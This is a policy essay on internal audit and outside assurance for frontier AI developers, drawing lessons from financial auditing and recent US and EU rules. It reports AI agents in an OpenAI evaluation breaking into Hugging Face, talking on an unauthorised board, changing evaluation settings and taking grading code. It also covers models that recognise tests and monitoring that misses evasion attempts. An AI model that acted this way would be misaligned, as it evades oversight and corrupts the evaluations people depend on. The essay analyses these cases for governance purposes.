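The evidence on whether auditor attestation of internal controls reduces restatements is mixed. In SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, reproduced by GAO, an average of 2.5% of exempt companies that weren't emerging growth companies made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7% of companies in the next size band, which needed an attestation. The rate was 1.5% for the largest companies and 4% for emerging growth companies, which are exempt and usually young. A company's age seems to have mattered more than its exemption. Attestation could also be preventing some errors while revealing others, which would leave the rate about the same.

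Later data look worse for exempt companies. They accounted for 62% of restatements in 2023. SEC officials told GAO that exempt companies make up 49% of companies that file reports, which would mean they restate about 1.7 times as often as the others. But restatements include minor corrections, and exempt companies are smaller, and smaller companies tend to have weaker controls. In 2021 their share reached 77%, mostly because of special purpose acquisition companies, which are shell companies that raise money to buy a real business.

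GAO also drew its own sample of 100 restatements. Among the exempt companies, 41 of 56 (73%) said they had both ineffective controls and a material weakness, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). With samples this small, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The comparison also includes only companies that had made a mistake, so it can't show whether exempt companies make more mistakes.

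Auditors often miss weak controls in these attestations. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. Auditors had criticised the controls of only 34% of these companies while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. They had given the other 66% a clean opinion, which they revised after the problem became public. A separate study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of them (28%).

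If a third of serious failures come with advance notice, a board or regulator that acts on the notice can still prevent some harm. But a clean opinion does not prove that nothing is wrong, even though these auditors have detailed standards, decades of practice and inspectors who check their work.

Investors seem to know that exempt companies are riskier. GAO describes studies in which emerging growth companies had to sell their shares for less when they first listed and had wider gaps between buyers' and sellers' prices. These companies therefore pay for part of the uncertainty they create, which gives them a reason to get an attestation voluntarily. People who might be hurt by a dangerous AI model have no comparable way to charge its developer for the risk.

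Research hasn't settled whether Section 404 was worth it, despite more than twenty years and a great deal of public data on thousands of companies. *Internal Control in Accounting Research*, a literature review, cites an earlier review by Coates and Srinivasan (2015), which concluded that the act improved financial reporting but that its net benefit to society remained uncertain.

### The 2026 proposal

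The SEC may soon exempt most listed companies from auditor attestation of their controls. On 19 May 2026 it proposed to require attestations only for companies whose public float has been at least $2 billion for two years in a row, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Management at every listed company would still have to assess the company's controls, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October.

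Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Significant Overhaul of Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that its proposal would let another 1,721 companies qualify for lighter rules, bringing the total to 80.7% of all companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, supports simpler categories but objected to the proposal in a comment letter. He argues that Congress meant the relief for emerging growth companies to be a temporary on-ramp for new companies, and that the SEC would make it the permanent default. He also questions whether the SEC has the authority to exempt so many companies from rules that Congress wrote for them.

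Under the SEC's proposal, each company would keep its filer status for at least two annual cycles and know of any change at least a year ahead (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief*, 2026). That notice would help a growing company prepare for its first attestation or, if it preferred, shrink its float instead.

The best argument for the proposal is that the SEC could exempt about four in five companies from the full rules and still cover most of what investors could lose. The companies that would still face the full rules make up 19.2% of the total but account for 93.5% of public float, according to the National Law Review.

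This works because public float measures the potential harm well. If an exempt company's accounts turn out to be false, its shareholders can lose their whole investment but no more. Float also doesn't depend on headcount. Suppose Safe Superintelligence listed its shares at its $32 billion valuation and sold a tenth of them to the public. The company has no revenue and a staff of a few dozen, but its float would be $3.2 billion, so after two years even the proposed rule would require an attestation, which would cover its accounts but not its models.

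AI has no equivalent of public float. The harm from a dangerous model can far exceed what its developer is worth, and outsiders might bear most of it, so it would be risky to assume that the largest fifth of AI developers account for 93.5% of the danger.

### What carries over to AI

The financial evidence depends partly on a settled standard, which AI safety mostly lacks. An auditor who attests to a company's financial controls works from a PCAOB standard, and an inspector can later check whether the auditor followed it. Schuett writes that best practices for assessing the risks of frontier AI have not yet emerged and that current methods look much less sophisticated than those in aviation or nuclear power. Two competent auditors examining the same safety tests today might reasonably disagree about whether the tests were adequate.

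The second is errors that researchers can count. Suppose that good internal audit halves a company's yearly chance of a serious error from 4% to 2%. Among 2,000 listed companies, half of them with good internal audit, researchers would expect 20 errors a year in the half with good audit and 40 in the other. They could detect that difference within a few years. Among ten frontier AI developers, split the same way, they would expect about one error every three years in total. It could take decades to find out whether the audits helped, and the technology would be very different by then.

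The count would miss some errors. Schuett points out that people have discovered some of a model's capabilities only long after its release, so a safety assessment could be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Models that recognise tests would make this worse because they could behave differently while being assessed. Accountants have to deal with dishonest executives, but they don't have this problem with ledgers.

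The size of the benefits in finance is therefore a poor guide to their size in AI. The findings about people and costs should carry over better. There is no obvious reason why an auditor chosen by the chief executive would be more independent at an AI developer than at a bank, or why managers would judge their own safeguards more strictly than their own accounts. The fixed cost of an independent check will also take up a larger share of the budget at a company with 15 staff than at a large one, whatever is being checked.

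Computer security is probably the part of AI risk where the existing evidence is most relevant. Schuett cites Steinbart and colleagues (2012), who found that internal audits of IT systems can improve information security. Protecting a model's weights is partly an ordinary security problem, with known standards and failures that auditors can test for, such as a former employee's password that still works.

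For other risks, auditors could plant errors and count how many the safety team catches. They might slip 20 faulty test results into the team's work over six months. If the team catches 11 before an audit and 17 a year later, the board has some evidence that the team has become better at finding faults. A developer with 15 people could manage this test, but the score would cover only the kinds of fault that the auditors thought to plant.

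## What the largest AI developers have disclosed and promised

Listed companies disclose enough about their controls for researchers to study what internal audit does, but AI developers have disclosed much less. In 2023 and 2024, Schuett saw no public sign of an internal audit function at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. This was fairly weak evidence that they had none, because a company can employ auditors without advertising them. In September 2026 these companies and three others promised the US president something that resembles internal audit, though the resemblance depends on the version of the promise.

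### Who has internal auditors

A developer's internal auditors might never look at its AI. They could spend the year on financial reporting, compliance and ordinary IT, which take up about half of the audit effort that North American audit leaders plan. So it isn't enough to know that a company has auditors, and for most of the large developers even that much is unclear:

| Developer | Internal audit function | Does it cover AI safety? |
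|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No public sign in 2023 or 2024, according to Schuett; now unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | No public sign in 2023 or 2024, according to Schuett; now unknown | Unknown |
| Google | No public sign at Google DeepMind in 2023 or 2024, according to Schuett; probable at the listed parent company | Unknown |
| Meta | Probable, as a listed company | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Probable, as a listed company | Unknown |
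| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Unknown | Unknown |

"Probable" rests only on Gomez and colleagues' observation that internal audit is standard in listed companies. "Unknown" doesn't mean "absent". Boards of listed companies describe what their committees oversee in the audit committee's charter and the annual proxy statement, so those would be the documents to check. But a charter that mentions internal auditors still wouldn't fill the last column. Better evidence would be an audit plan that includes the company's safety framework, or a job advertisement for an auditor who can judge a dangerous-capability test.

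Safety frameworks don't provide the missing information either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives low scores for internal audit, but it assesses only what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company could have a good audit team and not mention it there.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball summarises a Reuters report on the legal risks described in Anthropic's September 2026 share prospectus. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that errors, misalignment or security exploits in autonomous systems could have real-world consequences. The warnings don't identify who checks how well Anthropic manages these risks. Anthropic would need internal auditors if it listed on the New York Stock Exchange, though they wouldn't be required to examine its models. Nasdaq doesn't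 require companies to have internal auditors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Some reports call the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

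The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. In the first layer, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems. In the second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives everyone's reports.

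Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord leaves open turning the four steps into law later, and Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was a start.

The accord applies only to companies that signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, and neither did Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has a few dozen staff and a rapidly growing supply of computing power. An agreement among the leaders of six large companies was never likely to include small developers, but this leaves a small developer with a dangerous model outside its commitments. Smaller companies had already complained about an earlier voluntary framework, which the government worked out with the large developers in August and did not publish (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).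 Any developer can at least read the September accord and copy the parts it can manage.

### Do the pledges amount to internal audit?

Only one of the four layers comes close to an internal audit function, which has to report to the board independently of management:

| Layer of the accord | Nearest role | Why it does or doesn't count as internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor the models | First and second lines | Doesn't count: these are the controls that internal auditors would examine |
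| Internal team that checks the controls | Third line | Partly counts: it checks the right people, but may not be independent of management |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | External audit | Doesn't count, unless the board hires it to carry out the company's own audit plan |
| Independent board committee | The board | Doesn't count: it receives audit findings but doesn't produce them |

Monitoring models is easily confused with checking the monitors. Suppose a developer's software flags 40 sessions a week in which a model might be trying to get around a restriction. A monitoring team reads all 40 and finds them all harmless. Then an auditor stages ten fake break-in attempts, and the software flags only four. The monitoring team did its job properly, but the software was missing most of the sessions that mattered. A second team reading the same 40 sessions wouldn't have discovered this.

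The second layer of the accord would cover the auditor's job in this example, because the internal team has to establish whether monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The fourth layer refers to "internal and external auditors", which suggests that whoever drafted it considered the internal team auditors.

But the accord describes the outside auditor and the board committee as "independent", and not the internal team. Under the accord, companies should "empower" that team, which could mean almost anything. The second layer would allow the chief executive to hire, pay and fire the head of the team. The evidence from finance suggests that who appoints the head of internal audit matters a good deal.

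The team's duty to see that problems get fixed could also compromise its impartiality. Internal auditors routinely check whether managers fixed what an earlier audit found, but if the team designs the fixes itself, it will later be checking its own work. The accord's wording could mean either checking the fixes or designing them.

The scope is also narrower than Schuett's. A company could have excellent monitoring, a competent internal team and a clean external report, and still release a model because the chief executive overruled everyone. Internal auditors would ask who is allowed to do that and how often it has happened, but a team that checks only whether the controls work would have no obvious reason to ask.

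### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates, but the White House published a timetable after members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

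The wording has become weaker since September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the commitment to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The internal team checked the controls in the September text, but in the December text it monitors the models, which is roughly what a safety team already does. A press office may only have shortened a long sentence. But a company could keep the December promise by renaming its existing safety team, which would leave nobody inside the company checking that team.

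The same wording is a problem for the external auditor too, because a firm that helps to monitor a model day to day can't give an independent opinion on how good the monitoring is.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. Assurance depends on established criteria, but the companies are to hire auditors by the end of December and need not have minimum standards until a month later, so the auditors may have little to audit against for up to a month. They could help write the standards in the meantime, but they would then be assessing companies against rules they had helped to write.

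The board committee might also have little to read when it meets at the end of January. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, a rapid review of the kind Gomez and colleagues describe, which takes at least six weeks, would end around 11 February at the earliest. Only an engagement as short as Schuett's two to four weeks would finish before the meeting. The committee could still discuss the plan, but its review of compliance would rest mostly on managers' assurances that everything was going well. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

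The commitment to hold that meeting is also the weakest of the five, because the companies will only "aim" to do it. It is probably the most important one for internal audit, since without a committee independent of management, the internal team can report only to the people it is checking.

The accord also sets no qualifications for the outside auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if the government required accreditation, but the question is fair. AI auditors have no inspectorate comparable to the one that checks the firms auditing US listed companies' accounts, and even those inspected auditors miss most of the weak controls that later cause trouble.

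### The break-in at Hugging Face

The accord refers to models that hack into systems, which had happened recently. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

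According to Duball, The New York Times found that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about model cybersecurity months earlier. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives called for faster testing of models, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks.

It is easy to say afterwards what someone should have audited. In this case, though, a list existed beforehand. In December 2025, seven months before the break-in, Gomez and colleagues named the areas that internal auditors at a frontier developer could examine. Several of them apply directly:

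| Area on the list | What an auditor could have checked before July |
|---|---|
| Access controls | Whether supposedly isolated agents could reach one another or the internet |
| Logging and monitoring | Whether anyone would notice the agents exchanging messages, and how quickly |
| Incident response | Who could stop the evaluation, and how long it would take at three in the morning |
| Escalation | Whether staff warnings reached someone with the power to delay a test |
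| Release gates | Whether a test could begin before the security checks were complete |

The check on escalation looks the most promising, because it required no technical foresight. Very few auditors would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board. But an auditor could have asked security staff what worried them and traced what happened to each warning. The auditor could then have told the board, in a single paragraph, that nobody had dealt with the warnings.

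Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the attack. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether OpenAI had internal auditors at the time, exactly what the warnings said, or whether any director heard them. A small audit team might also have been busy elsewhere. If it completed four or five audits a year and had 15 areas to cover, it would reach each area once every three or four years, unless something such as a staff warning moved one up the list. The board would also have had to act on any finding, against executives who wanted testing to go faster.

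In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Auditors usually treat test results and system logs as evidence about a model. If the model can alter the test, they first have to check that this evidence is genuine, for example by having the computers send a copy of every log to a machine the agents can't reach.

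OpenAI now faces a class action over the break-in. If an internal auditor had described the weakness in writing in May and the company had done nothing, that report could have been the most damaging document in the case. Companies would do better to fix what their auditors find, but the fear of creating such evidence might persuade some executives not to have auditors. It may also help to explain why some companies prefer advice to findings.

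### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report illustrates what an outside reviewer can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

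A summary for directors could truthfully say "METR agrees that the risk is low" without explaining why, which is what directors most need to know. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, it could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same. Directors who had read only the summary might not realise this, and might wait for next year's report instead of asking to see the evidence again before each major release.

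METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It based this on examples that the public version leaves out, so outsiders have to trust METR about how serious those examples are, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

METR's review was closer to auditing than most outside work on AI models, because METR examined Anthropic's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Internal auditors are still needed, because they could have seen the same examples months earlier, followed up each weakness in the monitoring and told the board before Anthropic published its claim, though they probably couldn't have told the public.

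### A proposal for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most developed proposal for regular outside audits. In such an audit, outsiders would carry out "rigorous third-party verification" of what a developer claims about safety and security, and would also judge whether its models and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. The auditors would have deep but secure access to information that the developer doesn't publish.

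AI developers make safety claims to customers, governments and the public, who can't see the evidence. Internal auditors can see it, but they report to the board. An external auditor is therefore needed to examine the evidence and report to people outside the company.

The proposal is closer in scope to Schuett's than to a test of a single model, since it covers models that only employees use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. The third layer of the White House accord is narrower because it requires the outside auditor to assess only whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.

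*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which the accord lacks. A higher level allows more confidence in the audit's findings. The lowest, AAL-1, would be the minimum for any frontier developer, and the most advanced developers would aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Similar levels would make the accord's promises easier to compare. Currently, a signatory could keep its promise either by hiring an auditor to read its policies for two weeks or by giving one a year of access to staff and systems.

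The recommended level depends on how advanced a developer's AI is, regardless of headcount. A company with 40 staff and a frontier model would need at least AAL-1. This addresses the mismatch between a company's size and the danger of its AI better than any scheme based on staff numbers could, although the company would still have to find the money and the time.

According to the proposal, the field still needs high standards, so that audits don't become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the technology. It also needs many more auditors very quickly without a loss of quality, stronger incentives for developers to take part, and technical work to make the higher levels possible. Given these gaps, it looks ambitious for six companies to hire auditors within four weeks of announcing the deadline.

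### How independent the outsiders would be

Amodei proposed combining features of internal and external audit. In an essay on 12 September 2026, he urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and suggested that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm that they do. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the plan and its critics. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings.

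Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called this "extremely naive". He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million files is as stuck as one with none. But the more time auditors spend with staff, the harder it gets to criticise them. Chiodo imagines auditors who have a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

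They have a point, and Roussy's interviews with internal auditors in Quebec support it. An embedded evaluator would also spend all year beside the people under review, and would form social ties with them no matter who paid the evaluator's salary. Replacing each evaluator after a year or so might help, but they would leave just as they began to understand the company.

The right to publish also has limits. Anthropic could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though Amodei says it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

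Chiodo goes too far here. Some redaction is unavoidable, because a report that explained exactly how to steal a model's weights would help thieves. The "proprietary" and "legally privileged" categories are more worrying, since a company has a lot of control over what falls into them. If its lawyers commissioned an internal investigation, for example, it might be able to treat the results as privileged. One safeguard would be to let the auditor state publicly how many findings the company had redacted, how serious they were and whether the auditor agreed with the redactions. Readers would then know if, say, a report had lost two of its three most serious findings.

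Models can also behave differently depending on who is examining them. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. When that person appeared to be an AI lab employee, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length and more critically, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

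A model may behave better for internal auditors because they are AI lab employees, which is a slight argument for using outsiders. Internal auditors could reduce the problem by testing through ordinary customer accounts. Chiodo similarly wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't seem to detect an observer. Steinhardt isn't convinced by random sampling of real conversations, since it can't reveal a problem that hasn't happened yet.

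All of these plans also need people to carry them out. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. The size of the audit team would then depend almost entirely on the number of distinct roles at the developer, rather than the number of staff. With one auditor for each role, for example, a company with 1,500 staff and 40 roles would need auditors equal to less than 3% of its workforce, while a company with 15 staff and ten roles would need two auditors for every three employees.

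## How AI laws adjust their demands to a developer's size

AI laws give some idea of how much checking lawmakers think a small developer can manage. The European Union (EU) has a code that treats internal audit as normal at the most advanced developers but lets smaller ones do without it. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they govern themselves, and expect much less of developers with little revenue.

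### The EU's code for advanced models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has one set of rules for AI models and another for products that use AI. The strictest model rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose developers must test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, regardless of the developer's size. The European Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

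Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, covers models with systemic risk. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for those risks into four parts, much like the Three Lines Model with the board added. It has easier terms for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-caps, the next size up:

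| Responsibility | Larger developers | SMEs and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body | One director can be mainly responsible |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research and products | The same |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't also run research or products | At least one executive, with no stated ban on other duties |
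| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function or equivalent | The board itself periodically assesses risk management |

Of these rules, the one in the last row comes closest to requiring internal audit. Gomez and colleagues point out that, under the code, even larger developers can decide who provides the assurance and how to organise it.

The code suggests that a smaller company's board could approve the company's own assessment of its safety framework. The company has to do this assessment at least once a year after it releases a model. The assessment covers both whether staff followed the framework and whether the framework was good enough, so it goes further than a compliance audit. But it isn't assurance, because nobody independent has to be involved. Three founders who are the only directors and all work on the model could supervise the assessment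 and then approve it.

These easier terms also apply to companies that aren't very small. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or total assets of at most €43 million. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026), from ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, describes a small mid-cap as a company that has outgrown that definition but has fewer than 750 staff and under €150 million in turnover. At the rough ratio from Eulerich and Lohmann's survey, a company with 700 staff and an internal audit function would have about two auditors. The code therefore lets some developers skip a function they could probably afford.

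The EU's code of practice makes fewer concessions to small companies on outside checks. A signatory of any size must have qualified independent evaluators test its model. It can skip this only if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. A smaller company can ask the EU's AI Office for help and can send it a less detailed report on the model. The security requirements are not relaxed for small companies.

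It is sensible for a small developer of a dangerous model to give up internal audit but keep outside evaluation, because its directors need to be checked more than they need to be informed. However, the evaluators examine the model rather than the company's decisions, so they might establish that it can write attack code without learning that the founders ignored the one engineer who objected to its release.

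### Quality management for high-risk products

A ten-person company that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model would normally face a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems. Whether these rules apply depends on the product's purpose rather than on computing power. The uses they cover include recruitment, education and credit scoring.

Article 17 requires the provider of such a system to have a quality management system. In practice this means written procedures for testing, handling data, managing risks and reporting incidents, and a record of who is accountable for what. An internal auditor would find all of this useful, but Article 17 doesn't require the company to have an auditor.

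*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has made this duty easier for small companies since it came into force on 27 July 2026. Under the amended Article 17, the effort a company puts into quality management should be "proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation", and the text now names small mid-caps as well as SMEs. But every provider must still keep the "degree of rigour" needed to comply with the Act. A 12-person company could presumably have one employee run both testing and incident reporting, but it couldn't cite a staff shortage as a reason to test its recruitment tool only on men.

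Article 63 originally let microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. The Digital Omnibus on AI extends this to all SMEs without "partner" or "linked" enterprises, which roughly means that no other company owns a quarter or more of them and they own no such stake in another company. Small mid-caps don't qualify, although the European Commission had planned guidelines on simplified quality management for them as well as for SMEs. Small mid-caps do get a shorter form for technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept, and a lower limit on fines.

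The simplified route is narrow because the second paragraph of Article 63, which the amendment did not change, keeps all the other high-risk duties in place, including risk management, human oversight and incident reporting (the Future of Life Institute has the original text). How much the route helps depends on guidelines the Commission must write on which parts of quality management companies may simplify.

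The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly gained time. That seems right about the deadlines but a bit harsh on the other changes, since a documentation form that assessors can't reject could save a small company a good deal of work.

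### What compliance might cost

The best-known cost estimates come from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. It estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Meeting the other requirements would cost about €29,000 a year for one AI product, or 17% of its assumed development cost of €170,000.

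Much of this cost is fixed. A company with a turnover of €2 million would spend between 10% and 17% of a year's turnover setting up the system, and 3.6% a year maintaining it. A company with a turnover of €150 million would spend about 0.05% a year on maintenance.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, used the study to argue that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profits. The €400,000 appears to be the highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance. The 40% implies profits of €1 million. The loss would be much smaller in the second year, once the system was set up.

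CEPS researchers replied that critics had misread their figures. The 17% applied only to high-risk products, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies that weren't already meeting any of the Act's requirements. Many companies would test their products and keep records anyway. This is a good answer to the €31 billion estimate, but it is less reassuring for small companies. A company without a quality management system is quite likely to be small and new, so the study's worst case may be fairly realistic for a start-up.

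More recent figures are scarce. In August 2026, ACT put the cost of compliance for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros and argued that moving the deadline doesn't reduce it. That figure comes from the Commission's impact assessments and isn't a new measurement. The amending regulation acknowledges that late technical standards have made compliance "heavier than expected".

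All of these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The 2021 study predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it doesn't estimate what a small lab would pay to follow the Code of Practice.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have the most duties.

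SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* lists what the framework must cover, including the use of third parties to assess risks and "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The second item is the closest SB 53 comes to internal audit, but it only requires a company to describe what it does. A company could describe a safety committee that meets once a month and consists entirely of executives.

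California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by an outside auditor, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a less strict successor.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have far fewer duties. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Only large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and none may punish employees who raise certain safety concerns. But SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large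 frontier developers.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*, the amended act has two tiers of duties, and again only large frontier developers must publish a framework.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act changed which developers count as large. The original act set the threshold at $100 million in spending on computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's revenue threshold instead. A lab that spends $150 million on computing and sells almost nothing would have been in the top tier under the original act but is now in the lower tier. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty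 for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York could still require more, because its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department also supervises banks and insurers, where internal audit is routine, so it would be familiar with the practice if it decided to require it of AI developers.

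Other governments may copy these thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report treats which companies to cover as something California still has to get right.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three main proposals that would each let the federal government block dangerous models. The most demanding, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Two evaluators would be a much larger presence at a lab with 60 staff than at one with 6,000, so the definition of a covered company would matter a great deal. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to track the state thresholds.

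### A lab with 60 staff

Suppose a lab has 60 staff and €3 million in revenue, and has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In January 2027 it starts selling access to the model in the EU, California and New York.

| Rules | What the lab has to do | What it can skip because of its size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, secure the model | Nothing |
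| EU Code of Practice, if the lab signs | Bring in outside evaluators, assess its framework every year | The board committee, the internal audit function and some detail in reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Nothing, unless it sells a high-risk product after the rules apply | Parts of quality management |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a transparency report, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | The published framework, including internal governance |
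| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as in California | The published framework |

None of these laws would require the lab to set up an internal audit function, but the penalties it could face differ widely. The maximum fine for breaking the EU's model rules is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the lab could in theory owe five times its annual revenue. An SME's maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk products is the lower of those two amounts, which for the lab would be €90,000. California's civil penalties wouldn't apply to it.

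Small changes to the lab would alter these results, even if its model were just as dangerous:

- If the lab had used 5 × 10^25 operations, neither state law would cover it, but the EU's model rules still would.
- If its revenue rose above $500 million, it would have to publish a full framework in California and New York, even with the same 60 staff.
- If a chipmaker with 30,000 employees bought 30% of its shares, EU rules would normally add 30% of the chipmaker's staff to the lab's own. With 9,060 staff on paper, it would no longer be an SME, and the code would expect it to have internal audit or an equivalent.

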